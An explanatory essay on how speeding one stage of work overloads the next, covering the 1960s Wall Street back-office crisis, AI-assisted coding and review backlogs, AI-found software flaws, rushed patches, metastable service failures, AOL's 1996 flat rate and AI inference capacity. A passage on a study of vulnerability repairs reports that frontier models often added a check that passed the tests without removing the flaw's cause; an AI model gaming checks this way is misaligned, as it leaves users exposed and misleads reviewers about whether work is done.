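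The exchanges tried to give clerks time to catch up by cutting trading hours. In August 1967 they closed 90 minutes early for nine days, and in early 1968 they traded only four hours a day for six weeks. From June 12 they closed every Wednesday for the rest of the year. According to the New York Stock Exchange's *Crisis in the Securities Industry* (1971), trading hours fell 12 percent from 1967 to 1968, but the number of shares traded rose 16 percent. The closures only "push[ed] the volume into the remaining trading days and hours", a former head of the industry's depository recalled in *The Story of The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation*. A trade postponed from Wednesday to Thursday still added the same amount to the week's work. The clerks did gain a day without new trades, although Exchange executives worried that the clerks were treating it as a holiday.

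Restrictions on individual firms did more to limit the load. The New York Stock Exchange barred troubled members from advertising, capped the number of orders they could accept, and made some of them sell branches. At the height of the crisis, 47 firms were restricted, more than a tenth of those that dealt with the public.

Member firms also increased their spending on computers, from $28.5 million in 1966 to $100 million in 1969. But computers could not correct errors already in the records, and many firms stopped keeping manual records before their new systems worked. McDonnell & Co. spent $3 million on a system that failed, and by late 1968 the firm had 4,500 errors in its customers' accounts.

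The backlog began to shrink in 1969, when firms had more experienced clerks and trading volume fell by 7 percent across all exchanges. The exchanges monitored the backlog by dividing the value of fails by the value of a day's trading, which is Little's law rearranged as W = L/λ. The result at the end of 1969 was 1.8 days, below the 2.5 days they considered cause for serious concern.

Most of the failures came after this. In 1969 and 1970, 129 member firms closed or merged into others, and Financial History (2025) puts the total for the crisis at more than 160. Firms had taken on clerks, computers and long leases for a boom, but in 1969 commission income fell by 21 percent at firms that dealt with the public. Share prices also fell, which reduced the value of the firms' own holdings, and partners withdrew their money. Queueing formulas describe how long work waits, but not whether a firm can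 pay for the capacity it added or survive the errors it made while overloaded.

The paperwork problems and the bust made each other worse. Robert Haack, the Exchange's president, attributed 90 percent of the cost of liquidating the first ten failed firms to poor records. One computer error had hidden $7.5 million in liabilities at Goodbody & Co., the fourth-largest broker, which Merrill Lynch took over at the end of 1970. The Exchange enforced its minimum-capital rules leniently because strict enforcement, Haack said, "probably would have had half of Wall Street out of business". It committed up to $140 million, mostly to protect customers of failed firms.

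Brokers had resisted federal insurance because it would bring closer regulation, but by mid-1970 they were asking for it. In December Congress created the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which insured each customer of a failed broker for up to $50,000 in securities and cash, including at most $20,000 in cash. The industry funded it through a levy, and the Treasury backed it with a $1 billion credit line. The same law gave the SEC clear authority over brokers' finances. The SEC then required any broker who fell behind on bookkeeping to report it immediately by telegram.

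The reform that most reduced the paperwork was the Central Certificate Service, a project the Exchange had begun in 1964. The service kept certificates in one vault and transferred shares by changing entries in its books, which added capacity by reducing the work each trade required. It started with four stocks in June 1968 and covered about 1,200 by the following February, but technical problems held it back until August, and every state had to change its laws. By 1971 its managers estimated that it had cut the number of certificates brokers handled by 75 percent. In 1973 it became the Depository Trust Company, the central depository for American securities.

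The new arrangements soon had to handle heavier trading. In February 1971 investors traded an average of 19.5 million shares a day on the Exchange, over 50 percent more than in 1968. Fails at the end of that month were $1.8 billion, less than half their peak.

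## How faster work at one stage overloads the next

When work passes through several stages, the stage with the least capacity, the *bottleneck*, limits the output of the whole process. Speeding up any other stage does not increase output, and if that stage comes before the bottleneck, the extra work adds to the backlog. In the late 1960s, for example, Wall Street's back offices limited how many trades the industry could complete, however many the trading floor made.

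AI tools often speed up the early stages of a process, such as writing code or proposing an experiment, while people at later stages still have to check, test or install the result.

### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, who designed computers at IBM, described a related limit in 1967. Adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share. The same reasoning applies to any job whose steps follow one another. Take the original time as 1, and let a share p of it become s times faster. That share now takes p/s and the rest still takes 1 − p, so the whole job speeds up by a factor of

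S = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Suppose each change to a program takes ten person-days, four for writing and six for reviewing, testing and releasing. If an AI tool makes the writing ten times faster, writing takes 0.4 person-days and the whole change takes 6.4, a speedup of 1.56 times. Even if the tool wrote code instantly, the speedup would be only 1.67 times.

Even the 1.56 speedup is hard to reach, because people have to move from writing changes to reviewing, testing and releasing them. A team of ten has 50 person-days a week, enough for five changes without the tool and almost eight with it. To reach almost eight, the team has to spend about 94 percent of its time on those later stages. If four people go on writing full time, they produce 50 changes a week, but their six colleagues still finish only five, so output does not rise and the backlog grows by 45 changes a week. After four weeks,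 the backlog would take 36 weeks to clear at that rate.

A manager in charge of both stages would notice that one was overloaded and move people to it. That is harder when the stages belong to different organizations, as with the researchers who send reports to curl and the volunteers who read them.

The calculation also assumes that the later steps take as long per change as before. If AI-written changes are longer or harder to check, and the later steps take 9.6 days instead of six, each change takes ten days again. But AI can help with the later steps too. If it sped up 80 percent of the work tenfold, the team would be 3.6 times as fast.

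Eliyahu Goldratt, whose 1984 novel *The Goal* made bottlenecks a popular subject among factory managers, advised them to find the bottleneck, get as much as possible out of it, and hold the other stages to its pace. This goes against the instinct to keep everyone busy. Managers have to repeat these steps, because once a firm adds capacity at one bottleneck, another stage becomes the limit.

### Faster coding, slower review

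Software teams provide some of the best measurements of this effect because they keep detailed electronic records of their work. Faros AI, a company that sells tools for tracking engineering work, analyzed records from more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams for *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). Developers on teams that used AI heavily completed 21 percent more tasks and merged 98 percent more pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews. But review took 91 percent longer, the average pull request was 154 percent larger, and there were 9 percent more bugs per developer. Across whole companies, Faros AI found no significant link between AI use and performance.

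Twice as many pull requests, each taking almost twice as long, means nearly four times as many under review at any moment, by Little's law. If reviewers had been busy half the time, 98 percent more work would have made them 99 percent busy, and Kingman's approximation predicts that waits would then have grown many times longer, rather than almost doubling. The teams must have found extra reviewing time or read less carefully. The study compares teams that chose how much AI to use, so some of the differences may have other causes.

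Extra review work also falls unevenly. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers by Increasing the Technical Debt and Maintenance Burden* (2025), Xu, Medappa and colleagues studied open-source projects before and after the introduction of GitHub's Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Most of the gain in output came from less experienced contributors. The core developers reviewed 6.5 percent more code, and their coding output fell by 19 percent.

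There is also some evidence that writing more code does not always lead to more releases. CircleCI, which runs automated tests on other companies' code, examined 28 million test runs for *The 2026 State of Software Delivery*. For the median team, activity on feature branches, where developers work on new code, rose by about 15 percent in a year. Activity on the main branch, from which teams usually release, fell by about 7 percent. Only about 71 percent of main-branch runs succeeded, the lowest share in more than five years. The most productive 5 percent of teams nearly doubled their total activity, so the slowdown is not inevitable.

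Surveys by DORA, a research program at Google, suggest that some teams have adjusted. In 2024, AI use was associated with slightly slower software delivery and less stable releases. In 2025, when nearly 5,000 people responded, it was associated with faster delivery but still with less stable releases. All these studies describe older tools than those available at the end of 2026, and companies now use AI for reviewing too, which raises the oversight question of how far it can replace human attention.

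### Untested hypotheses

In science the slow stage is often the experiment. Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing and checking.

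Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validation the new bottleneck in science and asks how to keep peer review from being overwhelmed. Google sells some of the AI tools involved, but reporting a growing backlog is unlikely to help it market them.

A longer list of hypotheses isn't necessarily harmful, because scientists have always had more ideas than they could test and can ignore the weak ones. It becomes harmful when they can't tell which ones are weak, or when it crowds out better work. A backlog of software flaws is harder to ignore, because each flaw stays in the software until someone fixes it.

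### Software flaws, from discovery to installation

Different people often handle different steps in fixing a software flaw. Somebody finds a possible flaw and reports it. The software's maintainers then *triage* the report, deciding whether the flaw is real and how urgent it is. They write a fix, test it and release it. Every organization that uses the software then has to test the new version on its own systems and install it.

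AI has made the first step much faster. Published flaws receive a public identifier called a CVE. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs in 2026 by November 13 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*), while another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to AI. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and attacks, published records also grew because more organizations may now issue identifiers. That probably doesn't explain the whole increase, since monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

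Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers access to the company's strongest models, shows where work is delayed. Anthropic lists some of the flaws it has found in open-source software in a public ledger. By November 2, the project had 37,966 findings, of which 7,349 were in the ledger (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

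| Status in the ledger, November 2, 2026 | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |

Anthropic's own queue is longer still. In October the company had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed about 6,000 by hand. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies human validation as the bottleneck. Anthropic responded by letting maintainers request scans and do the triage themselves. It also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything at once. This relieved its own reviewers by passing work to the next stage, though only to maintainers who had volunteered.

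VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the ledger with its state eight weeks earlier, on September 8. In that time, Anthropic added 11,813 findings and marked 15 more as fixed. At that pace, maintainers would need almost 50 years to fix the 4,866 that are open.

The ledger probably misses many fixes, so that figure makes the backlog look worse than it is. VulnCheck has traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, twice the number the ledger lists as fixed, and notes that Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally and in bulk. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that flaws which partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products never appear in it. The ledger is still good evidence that findings are arriving much faster than maintainers can handle them, but it is a poor guide to how many flaws remain unfixed.

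Microsoft has sped up its fixes much more. It shipped about 100 a month in 2025. In October 2026 it shipped more than 1,400, compared with 1,261 in all of 2020, the previous record year (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). It shipped another 1,093 in November, bringing the year's total above 5,100 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix the flaws. It owns the code, employs the people who repair it and can hire more, while an open-source project may depend on a few volunteers.

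AI-written fixes still need careful checking. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious and complicated flaws under varying conditions. A repair counted as a success only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had a low success rate. They often closed only some of the openings, or added a check that passed the tests without removing the cause. Six difficult cases are weak evidence about routine repairs, and stronger models have come out since. But a fix that only looks finished adds to the load, as the clerks' errors did on Wall Street.

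Microsoft's speed in releasing fixes moves the bottleneck to its customers. Corporate security teams often test updates before installing them, in case a fix interferes with other software, and Krebs reports that the huge releases are straining those teams.

### How a rushed fix causes an outage

Microsoft combines many Windows fixes into one monthly package, so a company does not have 1,400 separate patches to install. It does have 1,400 changes that might break something. Suppose each fix has a one in 2,000 chance of disrupting a system that a particular company relies on, independently of the others. With n fixes, the chance of at least one disruption is

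1 − (1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ

If each fix independently has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing trouble, a package of 100 fixes has about a 5 percent chance of containing at least one that does, and a package of 1,400 has about a 50 percent chance. If hurried testing doubles the risk of each fix, the chance for the larger package rises to about 75 percent. Packaging the fixes together also makes it hard for the company to leave out the one that causes trouble and keep the rest.

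The company could test for longer, but once a fix is public, attackers can use that time to compare the old and new versions of the program and find the flaw. Google's threat researchers think AI is making this easier, Greig (2026) reports in *Google*, a story for the news site The Record.

Suppose five days of testing a security patch would cut the chance of an outage from 50 to 10 percent, and a break-in would cost as much as 20 outages. Testing is then worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in during those five days is below 2 percent (0.4 / 20). When attackers get faster, a sensible company tests less and has more outages, even if its staff are as careful as before.

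In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent all its customers a faulty update for detecting new attacks without first trying it on a small group, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. This costly failure illustrates the same problem, though AI had little to do with it.

A fix can also be so urgent that people switch systems off on purpose. On October 21, 2026, the makers of PHP, the programming language behind nearly 70 percent of websites, released an emergency fix for two flaws that let an attacker take over a server. Krebs (2026) reports in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* that government websites in Europe and elsewhere went offline that day, and that attacks had already begun. The flaws were decades old. According to the security firm Wiz, which helped find them, exploiting them took a chain of steps near the limit of what human researchers could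 manage, and AI made this easier. Claims Journal's *Critical PHP Flaws Spur Global Patch Effort, Temporary Shutdowns* (2026) reports that the rush to patch and the temporary shutdowns continued into a second day.

### The November 2026 outages

Three weeks later, several large systems failed within seven days. The table follows *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story.

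| Date | What failed | Cause given | Did officials or the company blame security patching? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 11 | Microsoft 365 | A server upgrade, and a hidden defect in a network fix from the summer | No, but Microsoft did not say what the fix was for |
| Nov. 13 | Federal Aviation Administration network | A malfunction | No |
| Nov. 16 | United Airlines | A system outage | No |
| Nov. 16 | JPMorgan Chase payments | A software bug | No |
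| Nov. 17 | Apple's App Store and Apple Music | An internal update | No |
| Nov. 17 | Marriott's website and app | A technical issue | No |
| Nov. 17 | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled routine maintenance | Yes, the director of national intelligence did |

The aviation failure stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. The government said it had no indication that the outages were linked or that an attacker had caused them. In a separate incident, attackers broke into an unclassified CIA system.

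Officials have linked only the NSA outage to AI-found flaws, and their accounts differ. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems patched after the PHP alert did "not come back up," including at the NSA. The agency mentioned only maintenance. Both accounts could be right, since organizations often install patches during scheduled maintenance. In October the NSA had also published an advisory urging others to install the PHP patches quickly (NSA, 2026).

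Microsoft said that AI and agents did not cause its outage. The defect had gone unnoticed since the summer, which suggests a problem with testing, but a network fix may have nothing to do with security.

In *Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once* (2026), Derek Thompson nevertheless lists rushed software fixes among the causes of the cluster, along with AI-equipped attackers and aging technology. Former security officials quoted in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also say that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime. Rushed fixes can cause outages, and the PHP work did cause some limited ones, but the November cluster adds little evidence for this. Showing that the week was unusual would require knowing how many large outages happen in an ordinary week. News coverage is a poor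 guide to that, because reporters look harder for outages once a few have made headlines.

### How dangerous the backlog is

Attackers exploit only a small share of the vulnerabilities researchers find, about 1.4 percent according to VulnCheck, which is roughly the same as before the surge. For flaws that AI discovered, the share was about 1 percent in July, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). By November, attackers had exploited two of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic.

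Even if the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays the same, the number exploited grows as the total grows. If the share were 1.4 percent in both years, exploited flaws would have risen from about 670 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026. Other lists show smaller increases. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that the US cybersecurity agency's list of flaws with confirmed attacks grew 37 percent faster than a year earlier, while published flaws rose 105 percent. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, a yearly rate about two thirds higher. The lists use different definitions, and all miss attacks that nobody has noticed. Exploitation is rising on all of them, and on two it is rising more slowly than discovery.

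Security teams can also reduce the load by choosing what to fix first. As of mid-October, the US agency's list for the year included only 26 of the more than 4,000 flaws that Microsoft had patched, and one security researcher advised companies to start with those 26. This works for flaws that attackers already use, but it doesn't help with a new flaw like the one in PHP, which attackers began using on the day the fix came out.

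Researchers at Talos, the security unit of the network company Cisco, expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. Existing programs contain a finite number of flaws, and each repair removes one for good, so a few bad years could leave software safer than before. But people and AI agents are now writing code much faster, and the outcome depends on how many new flaws they add in the meantime.

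Finding a flaw doesn't weaken the software, but a backlog of known flaws becomes dangerous when attackers can find the same flaws, or learn about them from a report or a fix, before the people affected can act. The most direct evidence of this danger would be attacks on flaws that were already in the backlog. Researchers could count these attacks if reports were dated, and that count would be more useful than the size of the backlog.

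Once a fix for a flaw is published, the risk depends on whether attackers can exploit the flaw before users install the fix. Google's researchers attribute the 2026 rise in exploitation mainly to fast attacks on high-risk flaws, rather than to an increase in flaws that attackers found before the makers did. The credit-rating firm Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. If attackers need days and users need months, publishing fixes faster also gives attackers more known flaws to exploit before users install the fixes.

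For flaws without a published fix, duplicates are a useful warning sign. Anthropic's ledger had two in early September and more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck interprets the increase as a sign that others are finding and fixing the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Some of the duplicates may be repeated reports from Anthropic's own scans. But if separate groups of defenders keep finding the same flaws, attackers with similar tools probably will too, and a flaw that waits in a queue for a year is much less likely to stay secret than it would have been in 2025.

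## How online services collapse under a surge of demand

A software project that receives too many reports still fixes some of them, but an online service that receives too many requests can keep every machine busy and do almost no useful work, because its answers arrive after people have stopped waiting for them. It can stay that way for hours after the surge has passed.

### From slow replies to no useful work

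Most requests to an online service come from programs, such as phone apps. If a program gets no answer within a set time, often a few seconds, it treats the request as failed (a *time-out*) and usually sends it again. This works well when a brief network fault caused the delay.

When requests fail because a service is overloaded, repeating them makes the overload worse. Waits lengthen as the service nears full load and eventually exceed the time limit, after which senders give up and try again. The service then receives these repeats on top of new requests. It usually can't tell that a sender has given up, so it also works through the old requests, whose answers nobody uses. Waits grow longer still, more requests time out, and useful work falls toward zero.

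Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Another task on the same machines cuts its capacity to 600. Requests start to time out, and the programs that sent them try again, which doubles the load to 1,400. When the other task ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the service stays overloaded because the load is still 1,400.

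Whether a service recovers depends on how long the disturbance lasts. Suppose the time limit for a request is two seconds and the service answers requests in the order they arrive. While capacity is down, the queue grows by 100 requests a second. If the disturbance ends after ten seconds, no request has waited two seconds, and the service clears the queue in a little over three seconds. If it lasts 30 seconds, the service never recovers on its own.

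| Seconds since the disturbance began | Capacity per second | Requests per second | Queue | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 | 700 | 1,000 | 1.7 seconds |
| 14 (repeats begin) | 600 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 2.3 seconds |
| 30 (capacity returns) | 1,000 | 1,400 | 14,200 | 14 seconds |
| 90 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 38,200 | 38 seconds |

A full minute after the disturbance has ended, the service is completing 1,000 requests a second, all of them too late.

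If programs make up to r attempts at each request and every attempt fails, the load is r times the original demand λ. The overload sustains itself whenever rλ is greater than the capacity C. The service in the example is safe only below 500 requests a second with two attempts per request, and only below 250 with four, so it was at risk at 700 even though its utilization was only 70 percent.

The collapse also requires that the service spends capacity on answers that arrive too late to be useful. If it rejected excess requests immediately and answered the rest in time, it would complete 1,000 useful requests a second. People want only 700 a second, so the overload would soon end.

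### Failures that outlast their cause

In a *metastable failure*, a *trigger* pushes a service into overload, and a *sustaining effect*, such as repeated requests, keeps it there after the trigger has gone. Bronson and colleagues named this pattern in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), drawing on failures at Facebook. They call a service stable if its load is low enough for it to recover from any temporary overload. A vulnerable service can handle a higher load until a trigger disturbs it.

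Companies run their services in the vulnerable state because it is cheaper. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. Adding a cache, a store of recent answers that deals with 90 percent of requests, lets the service handle 3,000. But if the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database, ten times its capacity.

The same researchers searched hundreds of public incident reports to find out how often such failures happen. They describe 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and attribute at least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud business over a decade to this cause. Repeated requests sustained more than half of the failures. The failures most often lasted four to ten hours, and the longest lasted over three days. Companies publish reports mainly about severe outages, often with few details,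 so the study is better evidence that these failures are serious than of how common they are.

A surge of demand helped trigger only about 35 percent of the incidents, while engineers' mistakes and hidden bugs caused about 45 percent. Growth in use still matters when something else triggers an incident, because it moves a service from the stable state into the vulnerable one, where a mistake that once slowed it for a minute can take it down for hours.

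Adding capacity can itself trigger a collapse. In December 2021, an expansion of one of Amazon's systems exposed a hidden bug that caused a spike in load. The outage lasted over nine hours and disrupted airlines and payment systems. Recovery can also overload a system. Another long outage of Amazon's cloud, in October 2025, began with a fault in the records that direct traffic to a database. After engineers repaired the fault, the system that manages Amazon's servers had so many of them to check back in that the checks timed out and rejoined the queue. Engineers had to hold back new work and restart machines to clear the queue.

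Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon, thinks Bronson and colleagues overstate how new the idea is, since people in health care, control systems and operations research know such problems well. The clerks' errors on Wall Street had a similar effect. It is still hard to predict which services are vulnerable. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) propose using queueing models, simulations and test versions of the service to do so.

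### AOL's flat rate

In 1996 America Online (AOL) was the largest online service in the United States. Members connected by telephone, and each connection occupied one of AOL's modems until it ended. Members paid $9.95 a month for five hours and nearly $3 for each extra hour. On December 1, AOL introduced unlimited use for $19.95 a month and automatically switched members to the new plan unless they objected, according to CNNfn's *AOL pricing draws fire* (1996).

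Members spent 46 million hours a month online in the third quarter of 1996. That rose to 102 million in December and 125 million in January, according to Wettlaufer (1997), in *Fool Conference Call Synopsis*, a summary of a call with investors. Most of the increase came from use per member, which rose from about 7 hours a month to about 17. Membership grew much less, to about 8 million.

AOL members spent 125 million hours online in a 744-hour month, so on average about 168,000 were online at once. In December AOL could serve about 250,000 at once, which was enough for the average but not for the evenings, when most people wanted to connect. The Independent reported that AOL admitted only 3.5 percent of its subscribers could be online at any one time.

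Some callers got busy signals for hours, according to the Roanoke Times' *Swamped AOL to Offer Refunds* (1997). Redialing added calls to a telephone network that Internet use was already straining. Shortly before the price change, the Los Angeles Times (1996) reported on a study of Silicon Valley in which 16 percent of local telephone calls had failed to connect. Some members who got through stayed connected to avoid redialing, which kept others out.

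AOL began asking members every 45 minutes whether they were still there, and disconnected those who didn't answer within ten minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AOL Disconnects Subscribers Who Don't Appear to Be Using Service*. The company thought hoarded connections accounted for only a small share of use. AOL's trouble was therefore mostly ordinary overload, which hoarding made somewhat worse. The overload lasted because the extra demand was permanent.

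Steve Case, AOL's chairman, said in CNNfn's *AOL chief faces the music* (1997), "We obviously underestimated the demand unlimited pricing would create." The company had tested a flat price and added about 60,000 modems in the second half of 1996, but it did not learn from the tests how much longer people would stay online. It then had trouble buying modems fast enough.

The attorneys general of 36 states had received thousands of complaints about AOL. On January 29, 1997, AOL agreed with those states to give refunds based on how little people had been able to use the service, make cancellation easier, and stop advertising for February. AOL denied breaking any law. Christine Gregoire, the attorney general of Washington, said AOL's marketing "clearly got out ahead of its technological capacity" (Washington State Attorney General's Office, 1997). AOL set aside about $24 million for the settlement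 and faced at least four class-action lawsuits.

AOL held its membership at about 8 million while it spent $350 million on expansion and rented another 50,000 modems from other networks. By autumn it had served more than 500,000 users at once, twice as many as it could handle the previous December, and had more than 680,000 modems available, according to The Motley Fool's *Fool Conference Call Synopsis* for November. By then, members were spending 173 million hours a month online.

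The expansion could catch up partly because use per member levelled off. A person can spend only so many hours a day online, but can run many AI agents at once, day and night.

### Supply and demand for AI inference

AI companies measure inference in *tokens*, pieces of text that average somewhat less than a word. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates how many tokens the world's chips could produce. The estimate covers the 3.4 million chips of Nvidia's two leading types sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, and assumes that they all run a single open model, Kimi K2.6.

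Chips answer a request in two stages. They first process the prompt, at a rate limited by their computing speed. They then generate the answer one token at a time, reading the model from memory again for each one, so memory speed sets the limit. Epoch calculated how long each stage would take and compared the results with 111 tests on real chips. The comparison lowered its estimate for one type of chip by more than a third, because real chips fall short of their theoretical speed.

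The chips can produce far fewer tokens when prompts are long. If each answer has 1,000 tokens, they could produce 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts, and 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. Agents often use long prompts because they have to keep track of documents, code and their own earlier steps. Epoch expects capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year at a fixed model size and prompt length.

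Nobody measures demand directly, but the number of tokens Google processes has been growing about tenfold a year, as has an estimate of the total for all providers. Epoch also estimated that programmers would need 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second if all those who use AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta. The chips could easily supply that for short prompts, but not for the longest ones.

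These comparisons are rough. The token counts combine large and small models, whose cost per token differs greatly. Prices also changed over the period, and more efficient models attract new uses while reducing the computing that existing uses need. Epoch AI concludes only that demand is probably growing faster than supply.

Suppose capacity is now s times demand, demand grows by a factor d each year, and capacity by a factor c. The surplus lasts

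T = ln(s) / ln(d/c)

years. With a threefold surplus and Epoch's growth rates, T = ln(3) / ln(10/3.4), or about one year. Even a tenfold surplus would last only a little over two.

By a newer estimate, surplus capacity lasts longer. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, Epoch, November 2026) finds that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while basic computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips improve inference by more than their raw speed suggests, although Epoch expects the pace to slow. The table shows how long a threefold surplus would last.

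| Demand growth per year | Capacity grows 3.4 times a year | Capacity grows 4.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.0 year | 1.4 years |
| 7 times | 1.5 years | 2.6 years |
| 5 times | 2.8 years | 13 years |

Demand growth is the least certain figure here, and it makes the most difference. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that OpenAI's researchers recently increased their use at that pace. That can't last, since it would mean growth of about 4,000 times in a year. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the computing hardware made over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, and ask whether there will be enough work for them. If there isn't, the shortage of computing capacity could become a surplus.

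A company can also run short of AI computing power while the world as a whole has enough. Much of the world's supply is outside the leading laboratories, and a provider can't use another company's chips unless it has arranged to rent them.

### Rationing and outages

AI companies have so far dealt with shortages mainly by limiting use. In late March 2026, some heavy users of Anthropic's Claude used up in 20 minutes an allowance meant to last five hours, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* Anthropic told subscribers that their allowance would run out faster at busy times of day. It also stopped some outside tools, including the agent program OpenClaw, from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. A few weeks earlier, the head of its coding product said the company had lowered a default setting for how the model thinks.

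OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as its coding assistant reached four million developers a week. Scientific American treats the closure as another sign that computing is scarce, though companies also close products for other reasons. OpenAI also stopped accepting new subscribers to its paid ChatGPT plan for about a month in late 2023, much as AOL had held its membership steady.

Lennart Heim, an expert on AI computing, told Scientific American that flat-rate plans cause trouble because someone who uses AI ten times as much costs roughly ten times as much to serve. On an ordinary online service, a heavy user costs the company little more than a light one. Heim thinks providers currently prefer limits to higher prices because limits let everyone use the product. AOL's flat price had a similar weakness, since each extra hour a member spent online occupied a modem.

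Outages at AI companies can have causes other than heavy customer demand. On December 11, 2024, ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services failed for more than four hours. According to OpenAI, a new monitoring tool made every machine in its large computing clusters send demanding requests to the software that manages the clusters. The overload also locked engineers out of the controls they needed to remove the tool. The size of the clusters made the overload worse, because each request took more computing to process in a larger cluster.

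### Defenses and their costs

The most direct defense is *load shedding*, refusing some requests so that the service can answer the rest in time. Engineers used it in over 55 percent of the incidents that Huang and colleagues studied. In the earlier example, 38,200 requests were waiting after 90 seconds. If the service admitted only 400 new requests a second, the load would reach only 800 a second even if every request were sent twice, and the queue would shrink by 200 a second. After about three minutes, waits would fall below two seconds and everyone could return. Until then, the service would turn away 300 of every 700 requests, and somebody would have to decide which ones.

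Programs can also wait longer before each repeat of a request, for example one second, then two, then four, with some random variation so that they don't all return at once. Capping repeats helps too. If programs may repeat only one request in ten, the load can't exceed 1.1 times demand, and the service in the example is safe up to about 900 requests a second instead of 500. These measures slow recovery from small faults, and a provider can't force every outside programmer to adopt them. Like Wall Street's Wednesday closures, they also help little when the original demand exceeds capacity.

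With *priority classes*, a service answers its most important requests first. Suppose capacity falls to 600 requests a second while 700 arrive, 200 of them urgent. The urgent requests use a third of the capacity and hardly wait, while 100 of the other 500 go unanswered. But everyone then has a reason to call their requests urgent, so the provider has to check the claims or charge for priority. Epoch AI expects high prices to limit the largest models to the most productive uses, such as coding, while everyday users move to smaller ones.

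A smaller model can also serve as a fallback. Suppose demand is 30 percent above capacity, and a smaller model needs a fifth of the computing for each answer. If the provider sends 40 percent of requests to the smaller model, the load falls to 88 percent of capacity and nobody is turned away. ChatGPT already chooses automatically between models according to the question. However, some answers get worse, and users who don't know about the switch have no reason to check them more carefully. A fallback can therefore reduce the computing load while adding to the work of finding errors.

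Finally, a provider can keep enough spare capacity to stay in the stable state. This protects users best, but it is expensive, and a company that orders too many chips may not find customers for them.

### Users who can't easily do without

People adjust their work to a service that is usually available, so an outage can cost them more than they paid for the service. Sullivan reported in the *Los Angeles Business Journal* that during AOL's troubles, a Los Angeles child care center that advertised on AOL received far fewer e-mails from new customers. *The Harvard Crimson* reported that online tutors had trouble reaching their students. AOL refunded customers at most $39.90 each, the price of two months' service, and did not cover lost business.

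An outage can also affect users long after the provider restores service. Suppose an office receives 600 inquiries a day and its staff can answer 630 with AI but only 200 without it. If the AI service fails for one day, 400 inquiries are left over. Once it returns, the staff can clear only 30 of them a day on top of the new ones, so the office needs more than 13 working days to catch up. It could recover faster with more staff, but it may have adopted AI to save on staff.

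Limits on use can have a similar effect without any technical failure. Someone who had built a daily routine around OpenClaw on a flat-rate subscription had to pay more or find another tool when Anthropic changed its rules.

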